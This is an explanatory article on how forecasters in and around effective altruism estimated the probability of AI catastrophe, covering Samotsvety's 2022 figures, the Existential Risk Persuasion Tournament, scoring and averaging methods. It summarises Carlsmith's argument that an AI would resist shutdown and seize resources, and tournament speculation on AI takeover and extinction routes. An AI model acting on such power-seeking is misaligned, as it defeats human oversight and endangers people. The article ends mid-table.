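# Forecasters in effective altruism who doubted high estimates of AI catastrophe

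## Who the forecasters are and what they were asked

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them have concluded that advanced artificial intelligence could end in disaster for humanity and that preventing this deserves priority. A smaller group in and around the movement publishes numerical forecasts, which others can check for accuracy. Some of these forecasters, with very good records, examined the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe and estimated probabilities far below those of many AI safety researchers, who work on keeping such systems under human control.

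Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) opens with a list of estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. The list gives about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment and 35% for Eli Lifland, one of the best competitive forecasters. Skill at forecasting therefore does not by itself lead to a low estimate, and forecasters disagree with each other as well as with researchers.

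### How a forecaster earns a score

Forecasters in this sense do something narrower than pundits. They give probabilities in answer to questions whose rules fix in advance what will count as a yes and by what date. Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021) gives an example: "Will North Korea launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014?" When the date arrives, a referee resolves the question, and forecasters can't then claim they meant something weaker, as they could if they had only called the event "a serious possibility."

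The marked answers show a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a lower score is better.

Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same five questions, and the first four events happen but the fifth does not. Ann said 80% every time, and Ben said 99%. An event that happens counts as 1, and one that does not counts as 0. Ann missed by 0.2 on four questions and by 0.8 on the last, so her squared errors are 0.04 four times and 0.64 once, which average 0.16. Ben's squared errors are negligible on the first four questions but 0.98 on the last, and they average 0.196. Ben leaned the right way as often as Ann but scored worse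 because he was too confident. The original version of the score, which the best-known tournament used, adds the same squared error again for the option "it does not happen", which doubles the results to 0.32 for Ann and 0.39 for Ben.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) puts Ann's 0.32 at roughly the middle of the field in that tournament. She was perfectly calibrated, though five questions are weak evidence of that, but she had no idea which event would not happen. If Ben had dropped to 10% on the fifth question, his score would have been about 0.004. Good forecasters need both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

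The measure does not distinguish well between very low probabilities, where most of the AI estimates lie. If one person gives an event a 3% chance and another gives it 0.3%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0018 and 0.00002, which are nearly the same despite the tenfold disagreement. The tournament organisers avoided the problem by choosing questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

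### Tetlock's tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did more than anyone to turn forecasting into a field of research. From 1987 to 2003 he collected forecasts from various experts. Kokotajlo reports that many did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, opened a much larger tournament. It began with five teams and ran for four years, with about 500 questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. Teams that missed IARPA's accuracy targets dropped out, and after two years the only one left was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with his colleague Barbara Mellers.

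The project had recruited thousands of volunteers online. They were not intelligence analysts, but they were unrepresentative of the general population, since 83% were men and more than half had postgraduate training. Each year Tetlock and Mellers picked the most accurate 2%, named them superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year.

Anyone who dismisses the superforecasters' views on AI still has to grant that they are good at forecasting some things. About 70% of them kept their place from one year to the next, and across all the forecasters, one year's performance correlated with the next at 0.65. Someone among thousands of entrants would finish on top by luck, but luck would not produce results that consistent. The best individual in the second year scored 0.14 (lower is better), while giving even odds on everything would have scored 0.53. Superforecasters looking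 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead.

It is harder to establish what they did differently, though one habit stands out, which is comparing a case with similar ones. Taking the inside view means judging a case by its own details, and taking the outside view means looking at how similar cases, or similar predictions, have turned out. One IARPA question was whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by the end of September 2011. A forecaster taking the inside view would study his health and his rivals, while one taking the outside view would count how often long-serving rulers lose office over a given number of months. Tetlock advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting. When the project's volunteers labelled their explanations with the principles from their training, only the use of comparison classes was significantly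 associated with success.

The distinction becomes contentious when applied to AI. The argument for catastrophe is mostly an inside-view argument about how a certain kind of system would behave. A sceptic can reply with the outside view that confident predictions about advanced AI have a poor record. But it is unclear which past cases resemble the arrival of machines as capable as people. Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should use the outside view far more than comes naturally, but allows that it may be no use for some questions about advanced AI.

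### Why effective altruists paid for forecasts

These probabilities mattered in practice to effective altruists because they rank causes partly by expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction corresponds to 800 million expected deaths and a 0.1% chance to 8 million. Even the smaller figure is enormous, and people who also count future generations get vastly larger figures in both cases. But a hundredfold difference in probability, which is a matter of judgement, can still change a cause's rank.

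For a while, people discussing existential risk relied largely on the estimates of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, constantly citing a table from his book *The Precipice* (2020). The economist Ezra Karger recalls in an interview that he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of such long-range risks and found none (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). They applied for a grant in 2021 to make one.

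Much of the money for this kind of work came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and by its own count has directed more than $4 billion since its founding (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* reports 31 grants in the area, totaling over $44 million and beginning in 2015. The funder said it was drawn to forecasting for accountability, because a number makes clear whether "probably" means 60% or 90% and can be checked later. Coefficient Giving closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026 but still pays for some forecasting through other funds, including its AI fund.

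Tetlock's project has two relevant successors. One is Good Judgment Inc., which Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes as a spin-off from the project and which sells the superforecasters' services to clients. Good Judgment's *How accurate are the Superforecasters?* claims that they have beaten every competitor they have met head to head, though the company is assessing its own product. In 2023 the company delivered superforecasters' judgements on one detailed argument for AI catastrophe.

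Karger runs the Forecasting Research Institute with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg. The institute works on questions the IARPA tournament did not cover, about distant events whose outcomes will not be known soon. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival for 169 superforecasters and experts. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records grants of $6.3 million to the institute over three years, given partly in the hope of reducing existential risk.

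Samotsvety is much smaller and more informal. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Lifland started it as a team on a public forecasting site, then invited others, mostly because of their records on such sites. Some members joined through friends, which Samotsvety acknowledges tilted the group towards effective altruism. A few members are also superforecasters. The group's joint estimates of AI risk were well above those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

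These communities overlap a good deal. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the argument that Good Judgment's superforecasters assessed in 2023, worked at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the assessment. The FTX Future Fund had begun the project before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed. The funding came from people worried about AI, but the superforecasters still gave low estimates of the risk.

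### The argument under review

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes its case in six premises, which he lists again in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They concern what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness, as the EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* explains. The premises are that (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it is much harder to build safe ones, which never seek power in unintended ways, than unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to use; (4) some unsafe ones are deployed and seek power, with very costly results; (5) this grows until people permanently lose control to them; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. The middle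 premises rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Even without malice towards people, a system with a harmless-sounding objective would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off and to take resources that people need.

### Four outcomes, and what a figure leaves out

The last steps of that argument include several different disasters. Even extinction needs a threshold in a forecasting question, and the 2022 tournament set it at fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

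Existential catastrophe includes human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which there is no recovery. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the scholarship, also includes some stranger dystopias. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers and rejects a simpler definition, on which the term means only human extinction. AI takeover, which might kill everyone or no one, means that AI systems gain control over the world that people cannot win back.

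The four do not fit neatly inside one another. An AI-triggered war that kills a billion people is a catastrophe, but it is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuild. A takeover by machines that keep everybody comfortable and powerless kills no one, and whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's values. Carlsmith considers his final premise largely a matter of ethics, and gives this as one reason for not simply adopting the forecasters' answer to it.

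Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the tournament's results with earlier estimates. These included Ord's, Carlsmith's, one from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, one from the sceptic James Fodor, and one from the public forecasting site Metaculus.

| Estimate | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |
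| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Superintelligent AI leads to extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| Metaculus | AI failure cuts the population by more than 95% | 2100 | 1.9% |
| Fodor | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 0.0005% |

Carlsmith and the Sandberg and Bostrom survey give the same figure for different outcomes and periods. Carlsmith's estimate covers thirty fewer years and includes outcomes that leave people alive. The mismatch can be worse for less severe catastrophes. Hadshar also lists a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith in the row for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, with a footnote on what it measures. The figure is the probability that his first four premises are all true, and the fourth requires only about a trillion dollars of damage, which need not kill anyone.

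The conditions in a question can affect a forecast as much as the dates do. Samotsvety's members gave one probability for a "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", that is, assuming no other disaster comes first. They gave another for existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and that disaster is 10% likely if it does, could report a 10% risk when told to assume AGI by then and 5% otherwise. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their probability of extinction by 2100 when told to assume AGI by 2070.

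The condition also needs a definition. A follow-up survey to that tournament defined AGI by whether cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree, and "transformative AI" by a year in which the world economy grew more than 15% beyond its previous peak. Karger says that his team spent about six months on such definitions. They had found "risk from AI" used in the existing literature for everything from people being annoyed by it to human extinction, and they gave their forecasters about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

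## What Samotsvety's members estimated

In September 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety gave forecasts that combined to a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, meaning a takeover by systems whose goals conflict with what people want from them. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if someone develops AGI by 2070. Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, published an essay in January 2023 that was sceptical of the case for AI catastrophe, but the group as a whole did not share his doubts.

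Eli Lifland, who collected the forecasts, had expected "tons of skepticism" when the group discussed Carlsmith's report. But almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that people would lose power to AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Carlsmith's own estimate in the report was 5%. Lifland mentioned this in a book review, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked him for the numbers. The FTX Foundation separately asked for three more forecasts, and Lifland surveyed the members on all five questions.

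| Question | All eleven | Five with weaker earlier ties to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Members disagreed far more than the combined figures show. Their estimates of the probability of AI takeover ranged from about 3% to about 91%. Lifland explained that on some questions one or two members gave extreme answers at each end, while the rest were fairly close together. He would have worried more about a narrow range, which might have meant that members were copying each other. Sempere was one of the eleven, but the group did not publish individual answers, so outsiders can't tell which were his.

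Samotsvety did not publish its reasons either, because members did not have time to write them up. This makes the low forecasts hard to learn from. The member who said 3% may have thought that dangerous systems would arrive late, that making them safe would be fairly easy, or that people would notice the trouble and stop it. Lifland had explained his reasoning in the review, but his estimate was 35%, well above the group's.

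To prepare, most members had at least read Carlsmith's report, though those short of time skimmed it or watched a talk, and the group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. One of them, Lifland, had spent a year as an undergraduate researching how to make AI systems harder to fool, then worked at Ought, which applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

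### How eleven forecasts became one

For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, converted the rest to odds, and took their geometric mean. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80). The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product.

If five people answer 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%, dropping the lowest and highest answers leaves 5%, 20% and 60%. As odds, these are about 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0197, and the cube root of that is about 0.27. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds (0.27 / 1.27) gives a probability of about 21%. The ordinary average of the same three answers is 28%.

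One reason to use odds is that the result is consistent whether people estimate the chance that an event happens or the chance that it doesn't. If two people say 10% and 90%, their odds are 1/9 and 9, and the geometric mean is 1, or 50%. The geometric mean of the probabilities would be 30% for the event happening and also 30% for it not happening.

The method also gives more influence to a forecast close to zero than an ordinary average would, so an ordinary average of the nine forecasts that counted would probably have been higher than 25%. Because of this, and because the 91.5% forecast did not count, it is unlikely that one or two members with extreme fears pulled the figure up.

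### The five members with weaker ties

Lifland knew that readers might attribute the group's estimates to its links with effective altruism, so he calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined Samotsvety. Most of the five had had little to do with it, and one shared its outlook without taking part. They put the chance of takeover at 14% and of existential catastrophe at 23%, a little over half the figures for the whole group.

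The five thought transformative AI slightly more likely to arrive by 2100 than the full group did (86% against 81%), but they thought an AI takeover by then less likely (14% against 25%). A takeover by 2100 more or less requires transformative AI by 2100, so dividing the probability of takeover by the probability of transformative AI shows roughly how dangerous each group thought the technology would be once it existed. The result is about 16% for the five and 31% for the full group. These figures are approximate, because the two questions set aside slightly different earlier disasters and because a ratio of combined forecasts is not the same as a combination of each member's ratio. Still, the gap between the takeover estimates comes almost entirely from different views of whether advanced AI would go wrong.

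The 38% is conditional on AGI arriving, so it is better compared with the 31% than with the 25%, which is not. That comparison makes takeover about four fifths of the danger, with other AI disasters making up the rest. Using the 25% would put takeover's share at about two thirds. Even the better comparison is inexact, because the two estimates use different dates and definitions of the technology.

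The group had only five people, and dropping the highest and lowest forecasts leaves three. If all three had been 14%, changing one to 40% would have raised the combined figure to about 21%, provided the dropped high forecast was above 40%. A change in one person's forecast could therefore have removed more than half the gap between the five and the whole group.

Even a reliable gap would have more than one possible explanation. The more engaged members may have thought about AI for longer and understood the danger better, or they may have joined the movement because they already found arguments like this convincing. The five were also not complete outsiders by September 2022, since they had discussed the same report with the same colleagues, and several had become more involved in effective altruism after joining the group. Their answers do make it unlikely that the group's concern came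 only from its long-standing effective altruists, because the five had mostly arrived without that background and still put the chance of takeover at about one in six.

### The tenfold gap with Metaculus

When the forecasts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why Samotsvety's estimate of 25% was about ten times the 2% to 2.5% on Metaculus, and whether forecasts of such risks were too unreliable to use. Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus on AI. He thought it rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also objected that anyone can forecast there, whatever their track record.

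Another forecaster replied that Lifland alone had scored about as well as the Metaculus crowd, even though he had spread his effort over very many questions. If his colleagues were about as good, their combined forecast should easily beat the crowd's. A third person mentioned the running joke that nobody on Metaculus loses points for wrongly predicting that the world will survive.

These replies are mostly about who the forecasters were, but the questions also differed. The Metaculus estimate in Hadshar's comparison was for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of humanity, so it excluded a takeover that left most people alive. For this difference to explain the whole gap, Samotsvety's members must have believed that only about one takeover in ten kills nearly everyone. Some may have believed something like that, but the five questions didn't cover this.

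### Earlier dates in January 2023

Four months later, the research organisation Epoch asked the group for new forecasts of when AGI would arrive. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Samotsvety, 2023) reports the answers of eight members. This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a well-informed human with access to experts. On average, the members gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

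Samotsvety described its 2022 figures as "a bit lower", which understates the change. In 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. In the newer forecast, six of the eight members thought it more likely than not by 2039, while the other two put the 50% mark at 2050 and 2060. Part of the shift may come from the new definition, because a machine might pass for human in conversation before it could transform the economy.

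The members gave several reasons for moving to earlier dates. They had spent more time with the latest AI systems, and they had seen other people build new products on them and Microsoft negotiate another large investment in OpenAI. They had also considered some counterarguments, including the worry that the arguments they encountered were a biased selection, and still arrived at earlier dates.

Their method had also shifted overall towards the inside view, which meant asking how AI might progress year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether China might go to war over Taiwan. Some members still gave substantial weight to Laplace's law, a purely outside-view rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened from how long it has failed to happen. After *n* years without success, the rule gives a chance of 1 in *n* + 2 for the following year. If one counts from 1956,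 when AI research got its name, it gives about 1.5% for 2023 and about 23% for the following twenty years.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AGI was much less likely to arrive soon. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares their estimate of about 1% by 2030 with Samotsvety's 31%. The superforecasters were asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and they answered in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours also notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI than the superforecasters had. People who think AGI is decades away usually also give a lower risk of catastrophe this century, so the disagreement about dates probably explains some of the disagreement about risk.

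The January update did not revise the risk figures. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, but he remained uncertain about dates. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that AI far beyond human ability would arrive before 2028 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2165 or never. Sempere, who doubted high estimates of AI risk, co-founded Sentinel, a forecasting group concerned with large catastrophes, and took part in an interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre on The Sentinel Podcast.

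### Individuals who gave low estimates

Individuals elsewhere in the community gave much lower figures. One of the lowest is from Vasco Grilo, who by mid-2024 had given 78% of his lifetime donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety and had since come to prefer animal welfare. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€*, Grilo (2024) guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year over the next decade. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom if it came.

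A normal bet on extinction can't work, since nobody would be left to collect. Grilo therefore paid first, sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

The bet is very weak evidence about whether one in ten million is right. Grilo calculated that the bet would beat investing the money if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the payment. He could therefore have found the terms attractive even if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction by 2028, provided he trusted Colbourn to pay. Colbourn's side of the bet is no clearer a measure of what he believed. When others told him that an ordinary loan would have been cheaper, he answered that his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger.

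Grilo argued from statistics. In a reply to another writer, he pointed out that, based on the historical pattern of deaths, wars and epidemics that kill a tenth of humanity in a year look orders of magnitude more likely than ones that kill everybody. He asked why AI's pattern should be so different if it would kill mainly through war and disease. This is a good argument against anyone who infers that AI could kill us all from the claim that it could start a terrible war. It is weaker against Carlsmith's scenario, in which the AI has a lasting reason to remove the survivors. Few past wars and no past epidemics involved such a reason, so their record can't settle the question.

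He was answering Liam Robins, who claims no forecasting record and whose low figure depends heavily on other people's estimates. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started with 31%, based on his own view of the arguments. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were acting as if things would be fine. As one reader observed, these discounts capped his answer at 9%, however convincing he found the arguments for doom. Strictly, the discounts should multiply the odds rather than the probability, which would have given him nearly 4%.

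By August 2026 Robins had raised his overall estimate to 17.42%, as he explained in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins 2026). Most of the increase came from dropping two of the discounts and trusting superforecasters less. The probability based on his own reading of the arguments had risen only to 42%, from a figure for the previous year that he now gave as 37.5%. He took an ordinary weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on his own figure. Robins calls the weight largely arbitrary. The choice of average matters as much, since Samotsvety's way of averaging would have given him about 5% with the same weights.

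Wildeford, whose question had led Samotsvety to publish its numbers, also replied to Robins in 2025. He put the chance of doom at 20% to 30% but the chance of extinction below 5%. The rest of his figure covered futures in which people survive, perhaps pleasantly, but no longer control what happens to them. Grilo's estimate leaves out such futures, which explains part of the difference between his estimate and Samotsvety's. It can't explain all of the difference, because even a 1% chance of extinction would be ten thousand times Grilo's estimate for a decade.

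### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

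The leaders' median equals Samotsvety's combined 2022 estimate of the chance of takeover, but the question the leaders answered did not specify AI as the cause, and they disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One respondent would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still largely shaped the future. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

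The leaders are a poor sample of informed opinion, because people seldom become leaders in this field unless they think the danger is large. One critic complained that the organisers had also drawn mostly on one like-minded group within it. Samotsvety had chosen its members mainly for their accuracy on other subjects, and as a group they were still about as worried as the leaders. The 14% estimate from the five members with weaker ties to effective altruism would have been near the bottom quarter of the leaders' answers.

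## Why superforecasters gave AI extinction less than one percent

Samotsvety published its members' numbers without their reasons, but the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced both. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

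The institute had hoped for more agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction until the two groups converged on good estimates.

### How the tournament worked

Hadshar divides the 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so the 80 and 89 are probably swapped. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and biology, and only about 30 people contributed to the expert medians for AI.

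Every participant had to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

The superforecasters and experts worked in four stages. First, they forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. Then they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more.

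Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing and produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash, so people had a financial reason to be persuasive. Matt Clancy used the tournament's pandemic forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) and reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. He thought nobody could feasibly produce better forecasts of pandemic risks, though he did not assume the forecasts were correct.

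According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Some of those who stayed complained that the discussion was thin. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them.

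### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The organisers could promise prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and pay them when the dates arrived. That doesn't work for 2100, when few of the participants will be alive to collect. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect, a problem that the terms of Vasco Grilo's bet also had to address. Someone who cared only about the prize should therefore answer 0%, whatever they believed.

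Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual format suits these questions badly. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and early events that can stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find.

The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict others' forecasts. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts. If one participant predicted that the median for AI extinction would be 0.5% among superforecasters and 4% among experts, and another predicted 5% and 10%, the first would score better, because the real medians were 0.38% and 3%. The organisers could calculate these scores as soon as the tournament ended.

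The method relies on the assumption that if other people are weighing the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to weigh it carefully too. But it would also reward someone who thought a group was badly biased and predicted the bias correctly. Another weakness as a check on the extinction figures is that participants were scored on their predictions about others, so they could give any probability of their own without lowering their score. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well in this way are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows yet whether this holds over many decades.

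### The estimates

These were the medians for AI, with extinction again meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors and catastrophe the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
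| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters estimated a one in a million chance of extinction by 2030, close to what Grilo's guess of one in ten million a year would imply. Their estimate for 2100 was about 1 in 260, nearly four thousand times higher.

The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, meaning the death of nearly everybody (0.38% against 0.074%).

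Experts and superforecasters gave practically the same estimate, about 0.004%, for the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid. This suggests that the experts don't exaggerate every danger they study or handle small probabilities badly, as Karger had wondered. Their estimates were higher than the superforecasters' for dangers with no long record to consult, including nuclear war and AI. Karger cautions that researchers don't know how best to ask people for probabilities this small, and that both groups' figures could be too high or too low.

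In the first stage, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. After months of argument, the experts' median had fallen to 3%, which closed about half the gap in percentage points but was still eight times the superforecasters' final median. Karger was unsure whether the arguments had persuaded the experts or news about AI safety at the time had reassured them. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither side had materially moved the other.

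### The reasons for low estimates

Each team summarized its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and Hadshar collected the main arguments. The summaries often leave out who made an argument, so some of the reasons for low forecasts may have come from experts. The summaries are still the best guide to the superforecasters' thinking.

A common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to isolated tribes that need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Those tribes alone have twice as many people as would have to survive for the question to resolve as "no". An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt these people down. Another team thought it would be as uninterested in them as in raccoons. People would also fight back,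 and an AI that tried to seize mines and chip factories would face the armed forces of several nuclear powers.

The more worried forecasters replied that an AI might not need to hunt anyone. One team imagined a system that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its computers. Others mentioned engineered diseases, self-replicating nanomachines and weapons that no one has thought of yet. The doubters answered that designing a disease takes a lot of laboratory work, possibly with human cooperation.

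The examples of oxygen and cooling answer the point about motive, because remote villagers would die even if the AI had no interest in them. But they apply only if an AI can already remake the planet, and many of the doubters did not expect one to gain that ability.

The difficulty of killing everyone also explains only part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. The superforecasters' median for extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two groups had fairly similar views on how often a catastrophe would become an extinction. They disagreed much more about whether AI would kill even a tenth of humanity. The difficulty of killing everyone is also no reason to doubt that AI could take over and leave people alive but powerless, which the tournament did not ask about.

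The argument that society responds to danger applies to catastrophes as well. People would see the risk of giving an AI control over nuclear weapons and keep a human in charge. Governments would regulate the technology as it became dangerous. Safety research was already popular and would grow, perhaps with help from AI systems. One team added that forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no past cases to go by.

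Those with higher estimates replied that the same people would be under pressure to hand over control, because AI would be faster and cheaper. Armed forces, for example, want to respond more quickly to a suspected nuclear attack. Safety research also seemed to them to be falling behind. One participant cited another forecasting tournament, in which people had underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the one test somewhat related to safety. If AI improved suddenly, there might be little time to learn from a failed first attempt.

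The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger connects this gap with their estimates of risk, since someone can expect impressive machines and still think the world will absorb them gradually and under regulation. Gradual change would allow much more time for the responses the superforecasters were counting on to work.

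Many participants also thought that **people had overhyped AI before**. One team recalled bold predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that had not come true, and another thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was overconfident and had a poor record. Some doubted that scaling up existing kinds of systems would ever produce AGI, and expected AGI to need at least one more fundamental breakthrough.

The other side pointed to existing systems. In 2022 Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had programs that could solve mathematics problems, write code and draw pictures from a description. One participant thought that most researchers ten years earlier would have considered such achievements very unlikely. A field can fall short of exaggerated predictions for decades and then begin to exceed them, so past disappointments are weak evidence once there are new results. The forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, so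 anyone who uses them now has to allow for later developments in AI.

The superforecasters expected AI to keep advancing, but more slowly than the experts did. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while the experts expected this by 2038. A delay of twelve or fourteen years lowers the risk before 2100 somewhat, but seems unlikely to lower it eightfold.

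The remaining argument was that unprecedented events are rare. One team thought extinction was very improbable even on the most generous reading of the historical record. Superforecasters learn to start with this outside view, and it worked well enough for both groups when they estimated the risk from asteroids.

Participants who were more worried expected AI to depart from the historical record. They thought that once AI systems could do enough AI research themselves, each improvement would speed up the next. One guess was that reaching this point would take between 5 and 15 more factors of ten in computing power, or equivalent progress in software. One team noted that the language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic even though nobody had programmed it to.

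Machines that can outthink people have never existed, which is a reason to doubt that they will arrive in any given year. The lack of past catastrophes caused by such machines is much weaker evidence about how dangerous they would be once they arrived.

### If AGI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for new estimates that assumed AGI would exist by 2070. The answers show how estimates change when there is less doubt about whether AGI will arrive. Only some participants answered, so their original estimates differ slightly from those of the whole group.

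| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
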